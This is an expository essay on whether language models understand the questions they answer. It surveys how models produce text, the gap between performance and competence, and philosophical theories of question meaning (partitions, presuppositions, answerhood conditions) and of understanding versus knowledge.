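# Whether AI systems understand questions, and how understanding differs from answering correctly

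## Language models, correct answers and the dispute over understanding

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence systems understand the questions they answer. Long before such systems existed, Descartes thought that people might build a machine that imitates human speech, but not one that could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now appear to do what he ruled out.

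The disagreement is mostly about what a correct answer shows. A correct answer is an output that meets the standard set for the question, however the system produced it. Understanding a question means grasping what it assumes, what would count as an answer, and what the asker wants to know. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, so that one can say why an answer is right and what would change it. In people, correct answers and understanding usually go together, which is why exams work. It is much less clear whether they go together in language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, describes the field as still deeply divided.

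### How a language model turns a question into an answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections with numerical weights. The network works on numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. A fragment need not mean anything on its own. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with 359, 71 and 66291.

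The model then replaces each of these numbers with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes possible meanings of the token. At the start, the vector for "bat" may carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. Attention can also connect "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

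After the last layer the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on all the text so far:

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a language model should assign most of the probability to "be". A separate rule then picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and the computation runs again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. When tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing what a model has learned with a single sample of its output.

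In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.22 if that probability was 80 per cent and about 2.30 if it was 10 per cent. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses and on people's rankings of rival responses. Many recent models are also trained to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps first. As Lin explains, these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they are not a filter added to a finished model.

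### Why a correct answer leaves its origin open

Pretraining penalizes a language model based only on the probability it gave to the correct next token, and people who rank its responses see only those responses. Two models that produce the same outputs therefore get the same scores, even if one has memorized the answers and the other has learned a general method for working them out.

Millière and Buckner describe two common ways a model can answer correctly for the wrong reasons. The items in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may have appeared in the training text, or a superficial pattern may happen to correlate with the correct answers. They borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to measure. Performance is evidence of competence, but later findings can overturn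 that evidence. A system can also have the capacity and still fail the test for an unrelated reason.

Some critics argue that because developers trained the model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later stages of training and mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of the system. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point using evolution, which has produced territorial defence and social bonds from objectives as simple as staying alive and reproducing. The comparison removes one argument against understanding, but it is not evidence that models understand, since a simple objective is compatible with both crude and elaborate processes.

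### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), a group from philosophy, psychology and computer science, isolate the problem with two imaginary systems far simpler than a language model. Each receives a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. The first, LOOK-UP, is a table of recorded observations: so far in one second, so far in two. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from Newton's laws with the formula

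d = 0.5 × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, roughly 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For three seconds it returns 44.1 metres. A real object meets air resistance and falls a little less far, so the recorded values in LOOK-UP can be more accurate than the formula wherever the table has an entry. On the same test LOOK-UP scores 83 per cent and EQUATION 76.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and chooses EQUATION, because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about that the table at best leaves implicit. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised the same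 worry about mere retrieval with larger imaginary machines, Searle with his Chinese room and Block with a machine that stores a reply for every conversation.

The two systems differ on a new case. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds returns nothing. The table could be patched with a rule that averages neighbouring entries. Ignoring air resistance, the average for two and three seconds is 31.9 metres, which is only four per cent too high, and a short test might not catch the error. The rule fails beyond the last entry because there is no later entry to average. According to Millière and Buckner, sceptics see language models as a more sophisticated version of this patched table, which does well on cases similar to its training examples and becomes unreliable outside them. A literal table describes language models poorly, because they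 demonstrably produce text that their training material does not contain.

### What it means to say that S understands T

Chen and colleagues propose putting every claim about understanding in the form "system S understands target T", and defining S, T and "understands" before arguing over the evidence.

S may be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with a search engine or other tools attached, or a model and a person working as a unit. The choice can change the result a great deal. Lin reports a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the model first assessed each case independently,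 and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The trials used the same cases and scoring but differed in how the doctors and the model worked together, so a verdict on "GPT-4 and diagnosis" means little unless it specifies that arrangement.

The word "understands" raises the two scientists' dispute again. Performing well might *constitute* understanding, in which case there is nothing further to find out, or it might be *evidence* for understanding, making some further fact more likely. For example, a law student's high score on the bar exam normally goes with knowledge and experience that the exam only partly tests, and examiners rely on that connection. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored within the top 10 per cent. It had no experience of legal practice and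 may have lacked the ability to generalise that the exam picks out in people. If its score is evidence of understanding, the strength of that evidence depends on a connection that was established for humans.

On an *ability-based account*, understanding is the ability to perform well across a range of cases, such as making predictions, solving problems and answering questions about what would have happened otherwise. One source of this account is Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, which others have extended to say that understanding a word is being able to use it properly. Someone who holds this account need not agree with Dr Benchmark. Researchers usually build benchmarks to learn whether a system can handle unfamiliar items, and EQUATION does better by that standard. It is hard to know how far an observed success generalises. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum,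 one might credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Failing to predict how a feather falls in a draughty room would count against the broader claim.

On a *model-based account*, understanding consists of having the right internal representations or procedures. EQUATION also does best on this account, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. Applying the account requires specifying which internal properties matter and detecting them reliably, which is easy for a one-line formula and hard for a large neural network. Having the right internal properties may also not be enough for understanding. Few people would say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapplied it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded it. This objection leads many to favour a mixture of the two accounts,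 which Chen and colleagues allow.

So LOOK-UP understands more only if understanding is the same thing as the score on this particular test. That is hard to believe, because an examiner could raise LOOK-UP's score by drawing more questions from its table, or reduce it to zero by drawing none, without changing the table.

Either account can add a requirement about *history* or *experience*. Under a history requirement, the ability or representation must have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. Suppose a therapy chatbot has had long conversations with a patient called Alex. A second patient, Alex B., has never used the chatbot but would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because nothing else distinguishes the cases. Experience matters when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old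 daughter, "You don't know what love is." She means that the girl has not felt love, even if she knows the word. History might favour LOOK-UP on a narrow target if its entries come from measurements of real falls, but experience gives no ready way to choose between a table and a formula.

### The question, the subject and the person

The target T causes at least as much confusion. Chen and colleagues open by asking whether language models understand language, whether teaching systems understand the material they teach, and whether therapy systems understand their patients. These are separate issues, as an ordinary question is enough to show, but the debate often treats them as one.

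Suppose someone asks how far a stone falls in three seconds. Understanding the question means seeing that the answer must be a distance, and that the asker assumes the stone is dropped from rest, near the ground and on Earth. Understanding the subject means seeing why the distance grows with the square of the time. Understanding the person means seeing whether they are a pupil who wants 44.1 metres for a worksheet, or a caver who has just dropped a stone down a shaft and needs to know whether the rope is long enough. A child can understand the question perfectly without knowing the answer. By contrast, EQUATION arguably captures the subject but does not understand any question, because it receives only a number, and whoever typed that number had already interpreted the question.

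Sometimes nearly all the difficulty in understanding a remark lies in understanding the person who made it. If someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, they probably don't think highly of that colleague. Knowing what the words mean and what punctuality is would not be enough to infer this. Language models can make the inference, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Confusing the targets can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over tests of whether models can track what other people believe. In the original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so forms a false belief about what is in it. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and showed many examples in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, passed the original and failed the altered version. He concluded that such models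 probably do not represent other minds. In 2025 Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors to a failure to infer that a transparent bag lets people see inside. Many of the errors disappeared once the researchers spelled out that step, which means that much of the apparent failure to understand people was a failure to understand the physical situation.

### Three camps

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, divide the current debate into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" freely say that language models understand. Queloz and Beckmann place Piantadosi and Hill, Søgaard, and Cappelen and Dever in this camp. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also belongs here, since Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reported his firm view that the models understand. "Deflationists" reject the word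 "understanding" and prefer to speak of statistics or pattern-matching. Queloz and Beckmann's examples are Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender, Gary Marcus and Luciano Floridi. Browning and LeCun also fit this camp, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that they deny understanding because the models have no grounding in experience of the world. "Indifferentists" think the question does not matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann cite Krishnan and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini, and remark that people practise this position more often than they defend it in print.

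Some writers don't fit neatly on either side of this dispute. Lin says current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential kind that people have. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating understanding as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether.

Queloz and Beckmann argue against the indifferentists with the example of a doctor who has an unusual case and a model that scores 95 per cent on a diagnosis benchmark. Another model with the same score might rely on shortcuts, so she cannot tell from the score whether to trust this diagnosis. Looking up how the model did on similar cases would not settle the matter, because which cases count as similar depends on what causes the disease, and that is what she is asking the model. She therefore needs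 to know something about how the model arrives at its answers. This argument seems right for hard cases, where nobody can easily check the output. It is much weaker where checking is easy, as when a program either runs or crashes, and there the indifferentist loses little by not asking how the model arrives at its answers.

The authors also use this case against the deflationists. They argue that a doctor who speaks only of pattern-matching must still separate the patterns that follow the causes of a disease from those that follow the wording of case reports, and that in doing so she uses the concept of understanding under another name. Deflationists who object that the models merely exploit surface statistics must answer this argument. Browning and LeCun, however, could accept the doctor's distinction and trust the better model, and still deny that it understands, because they hold that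 no internal process makes up for a lack of contact with the world.

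## What it takes to understand a question

Someone can understand "Did Ann pass?" without knowing whether she did. Logicians and linguists have tried to say exactly what such a person knows, and most of their theories start from the answers. In 1958 the philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed three postulates about questions, which Groenendijk and Stokhof (2010) develop into a general picture in *Questions*. One is that an answer is a statement, even if the speaker shortens it to "Ann" or just nods. Another is that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The third is that knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an answer to it.

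On this view, understanding a question requires knowing its *answerhood conditions*, the counterpart of a statement's truth conditions. Someone who understands the statement "Ann passed" knows in what circumstances it would be true, but may not know whether it is. Likewise, someone who understands a question knows which answer would be true in which circumstances, but may not know which answer is true.

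### From sets of answers to partitions

Ann and Bob have each taken an exam, and each has either passed or failed. There are four possible situations: both passed, only Ann passed, only Bob passed, or neither did.

A simple way to represent "Which of them passed?" is as the set of its possible answers, here "Ann passed" and "Bob passed". Karttunen (1977), in *Syntax and Semantics of Questions*, takes this idea from Hamblin but keeps only the true answers. If both passed, the set has two members, and if only Bob passed, it has one. One of his reasons is that "John told Mary which of them passed", which contains a question, implies that John told her the truth, whereas "John told Mary that Ann passed" can be true even if Ann failed. Karttunen admits that he has no conclusive argument for the change. It makes little difference to what a question means, since anyone who knows the true answers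 in every possible situation also knows all the possible ones.

A more serious problem with both versions is that it is not clear why they count some replies as possible answers and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example of someone asking who is coming to a dinner. The reply might be "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Hamblin and Karttunen count only the first as a possible answer.

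Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984) avoids the problem by starting from complete answers. They treat a question as a *partition*, which puts every possible situation into exactly one group. Two situations belong to the same group if the question has the same complete, true answer in both. "Did Ann pass?" divides the four situations into the two in which she passed and the two in which she failed. "Which of them passed?" puts each of the four in its own group. With *n* candidates, this second question would have 2ⁿ groups, or 1,024 for a class of ten.

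This gives exact definitions of the different kinds of reply. Let P be the set of situations in which a reply is true, and assume there is at least one such situation.

- A reply is a *complete answer* if P lies inside a single group G (P ⊆ G), so that every other group drops out.
- A reply is a *partial answer* if it rules out at least one group (P ∩ G = ∅ for some G). Complete answers are the limiting case.
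- A reply is *irrelevant* if it rules out no group at all.

The table applies these definitions to five replies and uses "partial" for answers that are not also complete.

| Reply | Situations left open | "Did Ann pass?" | "Which of them passed?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ann passed | only Ann | complete | complete |
| Ann passed | both; only Ann | complete | partial |
| Bob failed | only Ann; neither | irrelevant | partial |
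| Exactly one of them passed | only Ann; only Bob | irrelevant | partial |
| It rained during the exam | all four | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The table doesn't depend on who actually passed. Even if both did, "Only Ann passed" is a complete, though false, answer to both questions. Someone who hasn't seen the results can therefore fill in the whole table, and so show a good grasp of both questions.

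The partition does not capture everything needed to understand a question. "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?" have the same complete answers, but only the first allows a plain "yes". "Did Ann pass?" and "Did Ann fail?" also divide the situations in the same way, but "yes" means opposite things in reply to them. Someone who knew only how the situations divide would not know which word to use.

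Other questions don't fit a partition. A traveller who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" needs only one shop, so if two shops sell them, naming either is enough. Both answers can be true at once, so the groups overlap. Inquisitive semantics, a more recent theory, allows this overlap because it counts any statement that resolves the issue as an answer. It drops Hamblin's postulate that answers exclude one another but keeps the link between a question's meaning and its answers.

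### What the asker assumes, knows and wants

"When did Ann stop cheating?" has a true answer only if Ann once cheated and has since stopped. Logicians call such a condition a *presupposition*. The possible answers are dates, and Groenendijk and Stokhof suggest adding a separate group for situations in which the presupposition fails. If Ann never cheated, any date, such as "In March", is a false answer. The right response is "She never cheated", which most theorists call a corrective answer rather than a direct one.

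Someone who understands the question can tell these two kinds of response apart. But a person who answers "In March" when Ann never cheated may have understood what the question presupposes and wrongly believed it. An experimenter who asks a language model such questions has to rule out the same explanation before concluding that the model missed the presupposition.

Whether a reply helps also depends on what the asker already knows. "Bob failed" is irrelevant to "Did Ann pass?" according to the table, but it answers the question for a teacher who knows that exactly one of them passed. Only two situations are still open for her, and "Bob failed" leaves only the one in which Ann passed. For this reason, Groenendijk and Stokhof's 1984 paper defines answers relative to the asker's information. A reply answers her question if, once she adds it to what she knows, all the remaining situations lie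 in one group. Some replies only make an answer easier to find. Someone who knows nothing about either result can't tell from "If Bob passed, Ann did too" whether Ann passed, but she can now also ask somebody who knows only Bob's result.

A reply can also be true and complete but useless. A father asks a school secretary, "Do you know which of them passed?" and she says "Yes." Her reply answers the literal question of whether she knows, but the father wanted names. The philosopher Paul Grice explained conversation through the expectations speakers have of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists them: a contribution should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more so, and it should be true, relevant and clear. The secretary's "Yes" is true but much less informative than the father needs. She may know this and simply be unhelpful, so her reply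 doesn't show that she misunderstood the question.

Grice's expectations can conflict. If the secretary has seen only Ann's result, she can either tell the father less than he wants or guess about Bob without enough evidence. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I'm low on gas" without asking a question, and someone replies, "There is a station around the corner on Main St." The reply is helpful only if the station is open, and seeing why that matters takes some grasp of what the driver wants.

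Understanding even a yes-or-no question includes grasping its purpose. The philosopher Daniel Vanderveken analysed "Is it raining?" as a request that the hearer either assert or deny that it is raining. Groenendijk and Stokhof object that the asker does not want just any claim. On Vanderveken's analysis, someone who tossed a coin and announced "It is" would have done what the asker requested, even though the asker wants to know whether it is raining. The philosopher John Searle distinguished requests for information from exam questions, where the asker wants the hearer to display knowledge. A benchmark consists of exam questions in this sense, so a system can do well on one without having to work out what anybody needed to know.

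Purpose matters most for why-questions. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, asking why something happened means asking why it happened *rather than* certain alternatives. "Because she revised" may explain why Ann passed when Bob, who did not revise, failed, but it does not explain why she passed rather than getting a distinction. "Why did Ann pass?" could be either question, and van Fraassen holds that it is not a definite question until the context supplies the alternatives.

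### Four combinations of understanding and correctness

A person may or may not understand a question, and may or may not answer it correctly, which makes four combinations. In the ordinary case, a secretary who is asked "Which of them passed?" understands the question, looks at the list and gives the right names. This shows only that understanding and correctness can go together.

A conjecture in mathematics is the clearest case of a question that people understand but cannot answer. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

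*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Whether he was right remained an open question for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Mathematicians understood the question throughout. They knew that four suitable numbers would refute Fermat, and they spent a good deal of effort looking for a proof that there were none. So one can understand a question without being able to answer it correctly, and a system's failure to answer does not by itself show that it has misunderstood. The same goes for an ordinary slip, as when a pupil sees exactly what the question is and then multiplies wrongly.

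A person can also answer a question correctly without understanding it. A tourist nods politely at a question in a language he does not speak, and "yes" happens to be right. A child overhears "44.1 metres" and repeats it when the teacher asks how far a stone falls in three seconds. But people also guess at questions they understand. A quiz contestant who picks one of four capitals at random usually understands the question very well but does not know the answer.

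If the tourist nods and "yes" is wrong, he has neither understood the question nor answered it correctly. Only the facts differ from the case in which he was right; he is the same. The example is needed because understanding and correctness are logically independent only if all four combinations are possible. Independence means that whether someone understands a question doesn't determine whether they answer it correctly, and whether they answer correctly doesn't determine whether they understand it.

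Correct answers are still evidence of understanding, even though the two are logically independent. A random guess has a one in two chance of being right for "Did Ann pass?" and, if the four situations are equally likely, a one in four chance for "Which of them passed?". The chance of getting ten unrelated yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin is one in 1,024, so a long run of correct answers makes guessing very unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against echoing, because a child who repeats what a reliable classmate whispers will be right every time. A question that the classmate has not been asked shows that the child is echoing, just as asking about 2.5 seconds exposed the table in LOOK-UP.

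Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish having a true answer from knowing the answer. Suppose Ann and Bob both passed, but the teacher wrongly believes that only one of them did. Someone tells her, falsely, that Bob failed, and she concludes that Ann passed. She understood the question and her answer is correct, but she does not know that Ann passed, because she inferred it from two false beliefs.

Fermat's question also exposes a weakness in the partition theory. A mathematical truth holds in every possible situation, so a yes-or-no question about it puts all situations in one group. Groenendijk and Stokhof call a question with only one possible answer tautological, and suggest that such a question never really arises. On this view, Fermat's question would be the same trivial question as whether two and two make four. That cannot be right, because Fermat's question took centuries of work to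 answer. The natural repair is to divide up the situations that the asker cannot yet rule out, including some that later turn out to be impossible. Before Wiles's proof, those included situations in which someone finds a counterexample. Answerhood conditions then describe what would settle the question for an inquirer, which is closer to what people mean by understanding a question.

### Can a program compute the answerhood conditions?

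One objection is that knowing what counts as an answer is too easy. The logician ten Cate has shown that, in the partition theory, the answers to a question are in a certain sense exactly the formulas that can be built from its instances. For "Which of them passed?", the instances are Passed(Ann) and Passed(Bob), which can be negated and joined to form others, such as "Passed(Ann) and not Passed(Bob)". A simple parser, a program that analyses the form of sentences, could pick out such formulas. It would do equally well if the nonsense word "zorped" replaced "passed" everywhere. It seems absurd to say that such a program understands a question about an exam.

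Defenders of answerhood conditions can reply that the program has only part of what they require. Knowing the meaning of the question, as Groenendijk and Stokhof define it, includes knowing which answer would be true in which situation. The program matches questions with replies without representing when each reply would be true. Given a sheet on which Ann has 62 marks, Bob has 41 and the pass mark is 50, it could not select the true answer, because nothing in it links "passed" to marks. It also starts from a formula in which somebody has already worked out who "them" refers to, and it has no information about the asker's purpose.

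This reply settles the case of the parser but leaves harder cases open. Given a written mark sheet, a language model can often name those who passed, so it connects "passed" with marks, at least in text. Those who think, like Browning and LeCun, that understanding requires experience of the world will say that the model has only connected sentences with more sentences. Answerhood conditions do not settle that dispute, because the theory does not specify how a system must be connected to the situations it distinguishes.

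### Questions whose answers nobody can list

Other critics think the requirement is too demanding. *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1967) rejects the claim that a question makes no sense unless the asker knows what kind of answer he is looking for. In its example, somebody asks "What is the meaning of life?" but can't say what sort of answer would be relevant. Later he falls in love for the first time and exclaims that he now has the answer.

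Some of this worry comes from confusing knowledge of what counts as an answer with the ability to list the answers. Someone who asks which of ten pupils passed doesn't have all 1,024 possible answers in mind, but knows a rule that generates them or can at least recognise one. Groenendijk and Stokhof also point out that a complete answer, in their sense, is a piece of information, and that there may be no language that can express it. A witness may understand "Who did you see?" and know the face well, but have no name or useful description to offer.

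It is less clear that this shows the man who asked about the meaning of life understood his question. He may have had a dim grasp of what he was looking for all along and recognised it when it came. Or the question may have had no definite sense for him until he fell in love and gave it one. His exclamation fits both accounts. A better test would be whether, before falling in love, he could have rejected some replies as beside the point. If he would have turned down "42" and hesitated over "to serve others", he already knew something, though not much, about what would count as an answer.

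### How understanding a question comes in degrees

That man's case is easier to describe if understanding a question can be partial. *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014), a paper on Hamblin's postulate about knowing what counts as an answer, concludes that understanding a question is a matter of degree. It approaches meaning through the inferences that sentences allow and takes a question's content to consist of its presuppositions. It argues that the postulate holds only for that content, and only after considerable revision.

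Everyday cases support this. A patient who asks "Is the tumour malignant?" knows that the answer is yes or no, and that yes is bad news. The pathologist also knows which features of the tissue would make the answer yes. Both understand the question, but the pathologist can match answers to situations in far more detail. But the patient may have a much better idea of why he is asking. He may want to know whether to cancel a wedding in June, and a precise account of cell types would not help him decide.

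So there is no single scale for understanding a question. One respondent may correctly sort answers into complete, partial and irrelevant but miss a false presupposition. Another may see what the asker wants but be vague about what would make each answer true. Testing whether a language model understands a question therefore takes several checks: whether it sorts answers correctly, whether it can match them to the situations that would make them true, and whether its reply changes when the asker's assumptions, knowledge or purpose change. Averaging the results would hide cases where a system does well on one check and badly on another.

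## Knowing that an answer is right and understanding why it is right

A person can understand a question, get the right answer from an expert and still not understand why it is right. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm retells Duncan Pritchard's example of this, a standard one in the philosophy of knowledge. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that the wiring was faulty. The chief is right and the boy believes him, so the boy seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and he couldn't say whether the house would have burned with the power switched off. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

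Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining just by looking outside, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves connections. For example, people understand a coffee spill by linking it to the knee that bumped the table. A feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone has made the right connections. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how pedals drive a bicycle but are very wrong.

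### What the boy cannot do

Alison Hills has tried to say exactly what people like the boy lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six abilities that she thinks are necessary for understanding why something is so. Applied to the fire, they are the abilities to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the house burned down;
2. explain it in one's own words;
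3. conclude from the faulty wiring that the house would burn down, or probably would;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a barn where rats have chewed the cables;
5. name the faulty wiring as the explanation on hearing of the fire;
6. name the right explanation in a similar case, such as a fire that began in an overloaded socket.

The boy can manage the fifth ability by repeating what the chief said. He lacks the fourth and sixth because nobody has told him about barns or sockets. In Hills's own example, which is a moral one, someone might accept on good authority that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer, and then have no answer when asked about fish. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require others.

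The list was made for people, and some of its items are weaker evidence of understanding in a language model. A boy who has only memorised a sentence finds it hard to put in his own words, so rephrasing it is good evidence that he understands it. Language models rephrase text easily, so most of the evidence that they understand has to come from how they handle similar cases.

James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The fire chief can say that a fuse would probably have prevented the fire by cutting the current, and that a different colour of paint would have changed nothing. Understanding the fire includes knowing what made no difference to it as well as what did.

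Other philosophers speak of "grasping" connections. Jonathan Kvanvig says that to understand a subject is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for not explaining what grasping is. Grimm uses Woodward's questions to fill this gap. On his view, a person grasps a connection if she can see how a change in one thing would, or would not, change another. He compares this to having a map of what depends on what. For the fire, the map might run from damaged cable to heat to burning timber. Someone who has the map can imagine a change at one point, such as a fuse that keeps the cable cool, and trace its effects through the rest.

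Kvanvig thinks understanding means grasping connections between pieces of information, while Grimm thinks the connections are between things in the world. The difference matters because a conspiracy theorist's beliefs may be consistent with one another and still be wrong about what caused what. Kvanvig avoids counting him as someone who understands by also requiring that a person's central beliefs about the subject be true.

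Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a kind of compression. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes this as having a compact representation from which one can recover the relevant information, rather than a long list of facts. This view explains why EQUATION seems to understand more than LOOK-UP. But a compact rule can predict events without explaining them. "When the barometer falls, a storm follows" summarizes many observations, yet someone who knew only this rule might try to prevent a storm by holding the needle still. Wei therefore requires a useful compression to keep enough information to support an explanation. For example, "Lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started it" lists possible causes of a forest fire but doesn't identify the actual one.

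### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Pritchard and Hills say that knowing why something happened is not enough for understanding why, since the boy knows that the wiring caused the fire but doesn't understand why the house burned down. Paulina Sliwa says that his knowledge is enough for understanding why it did, though perhaps not for understanding it very well.

An everyday example makes her position more attractive. Most people who chop onions would say they understand why their eyes are watering, but few could name the sulphur compounds responsible. Grimm argues that if understanding required knowing the chemistry, it would seem to require knowing the underlying physics too, and then hardly anybody would understand anything. He would credit the boy with some understanding if the boy sees that there would have been no fire had the wiring been sound, and he would credit the chief with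 much more.

Grimm also doubts whether the boy in Pritchard's story knows as much as Pritchard assumes. To believe that one thing happened *because of* another, a person may need to see that changing the first would have changed the second. If the boy doesn't see this, he may believe only that whatever the chief said is true, or he may be merely repeating the words. In that case he lacks both the knowledge and the understanding, so he is not a counterexample to Sliwa's view.

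Another argument for distinguishing understanding from knowledge concerns luck. Suppose many people offer plausible but false accounts of the fire, and the boy's father happens to ask the only person whose account is correct. Pritchard holds that the father can come to understand why the house burned down but does not know why, because he could so easily have asked someone else. Opponents reply that luck undermines both. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, had already argued that the kinds of accidents that prevent a true belief from being knowledge can also prevent understanding. Intuitions about such cases vary, and the experiments reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give only mixed support to the view that understanding is compatible with this kind of luck.

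The abilities on Hills's list do not settle the matter either. In *Understanding*, Sullivan accepts that understanding why involves abilities, but argues that people use the same cognitive abilities in ordinary knowledge of facts. Christoph Kelp instead imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference. If it understands everything, then understanding does not consist in manipulating information. A defender of Hills can answer that the being may have the abilities without ever using them.

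Wei's logic makes it easier to see how much of this is a dispute about where to set the bar. Write *t* : *p* for "*t* explains *p*", and K for "the person knows that". Knowing why *p* is so then requires some explanation *t* such that

K(*t* : *p*)

and ordinary understanding requires two explanations, such that

K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *p*))

Here *t*₁ explains *p*, and *t*₂ explains why *t*₁ explains *p*. The boy knows *t*₁, the faulty wiring. The chief also knows *t*₂, that current heats a damaged cable until the timber around it catches fire. Wei treats the boy's state as a minimal level of understanding and the chief's as a higher one, with further levels for scientists. Sliwa and Pritchard could both accept this description. They would agree about what the boy would have to learn but still disagree about whether the lowest level counts as understanding.

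### False theories that help people understand

If falsehoods can contribute to understanding, then understanding may differ from knowledge, which has to be true. Linda Zagzebski's example is the rule that objects falling in a vacuum near the Earth speed up by 32 feet per second every second. The rule ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, so it is not strictly true. She thinks it gives people more understanding for most purposes than the truth would, because the truth is far too complicated to use.

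Pritchard replies that people can use a false statement without believing it. Chemists use the ideal gas law knowing that it describes a gas that does not exist, and a chemist who took the law to be literally true would understand gases less well. Michael Strevens offers an explanation of why such laws help. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, which correctly indicates that those forces make no difference to how pressure changes with volume.

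This reply works well for the gas law, but less well for Catherine Elgin's example of Copernicus. He actually believed that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle, which was false and central to his theory. Elgin says that he still understood the planets better than Ptolemy, who had put the Earth at the centre. It seems most accurate to say that Copernicus understood which body goes round which and was wrong about the shape of the path. His understanding was then partial, and the false part of his theory did not contribute to it. But in that case Kvanvig's condition that all central beliefs be true looks too strict.

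### Systems whose beliefs are in doubt

Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems believe anything. If Sliwa is right that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and language models have no beliefs, then they understand nothing, however well they answer Woodward's questions. Chen and colleagues suggest extending such accounts to representations that have similar causal or explanatory content but are not beliefs. The accounts could then be applied to machines, but understanding would no longer be a kind of knowledge.

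Hills's account is easier to apply, because a tester can give the model a new case and see what it concludes without first deciding whether it believes its conclusion. A strict critic could still say that drawing a conclusion means coming to believe it, and that a model only produces the sentence. Grimm calls understanding a kind of knowledge, so his account also raises the question of belief, but the part about tracing a change through a set of dependencies can be tested in the same way.

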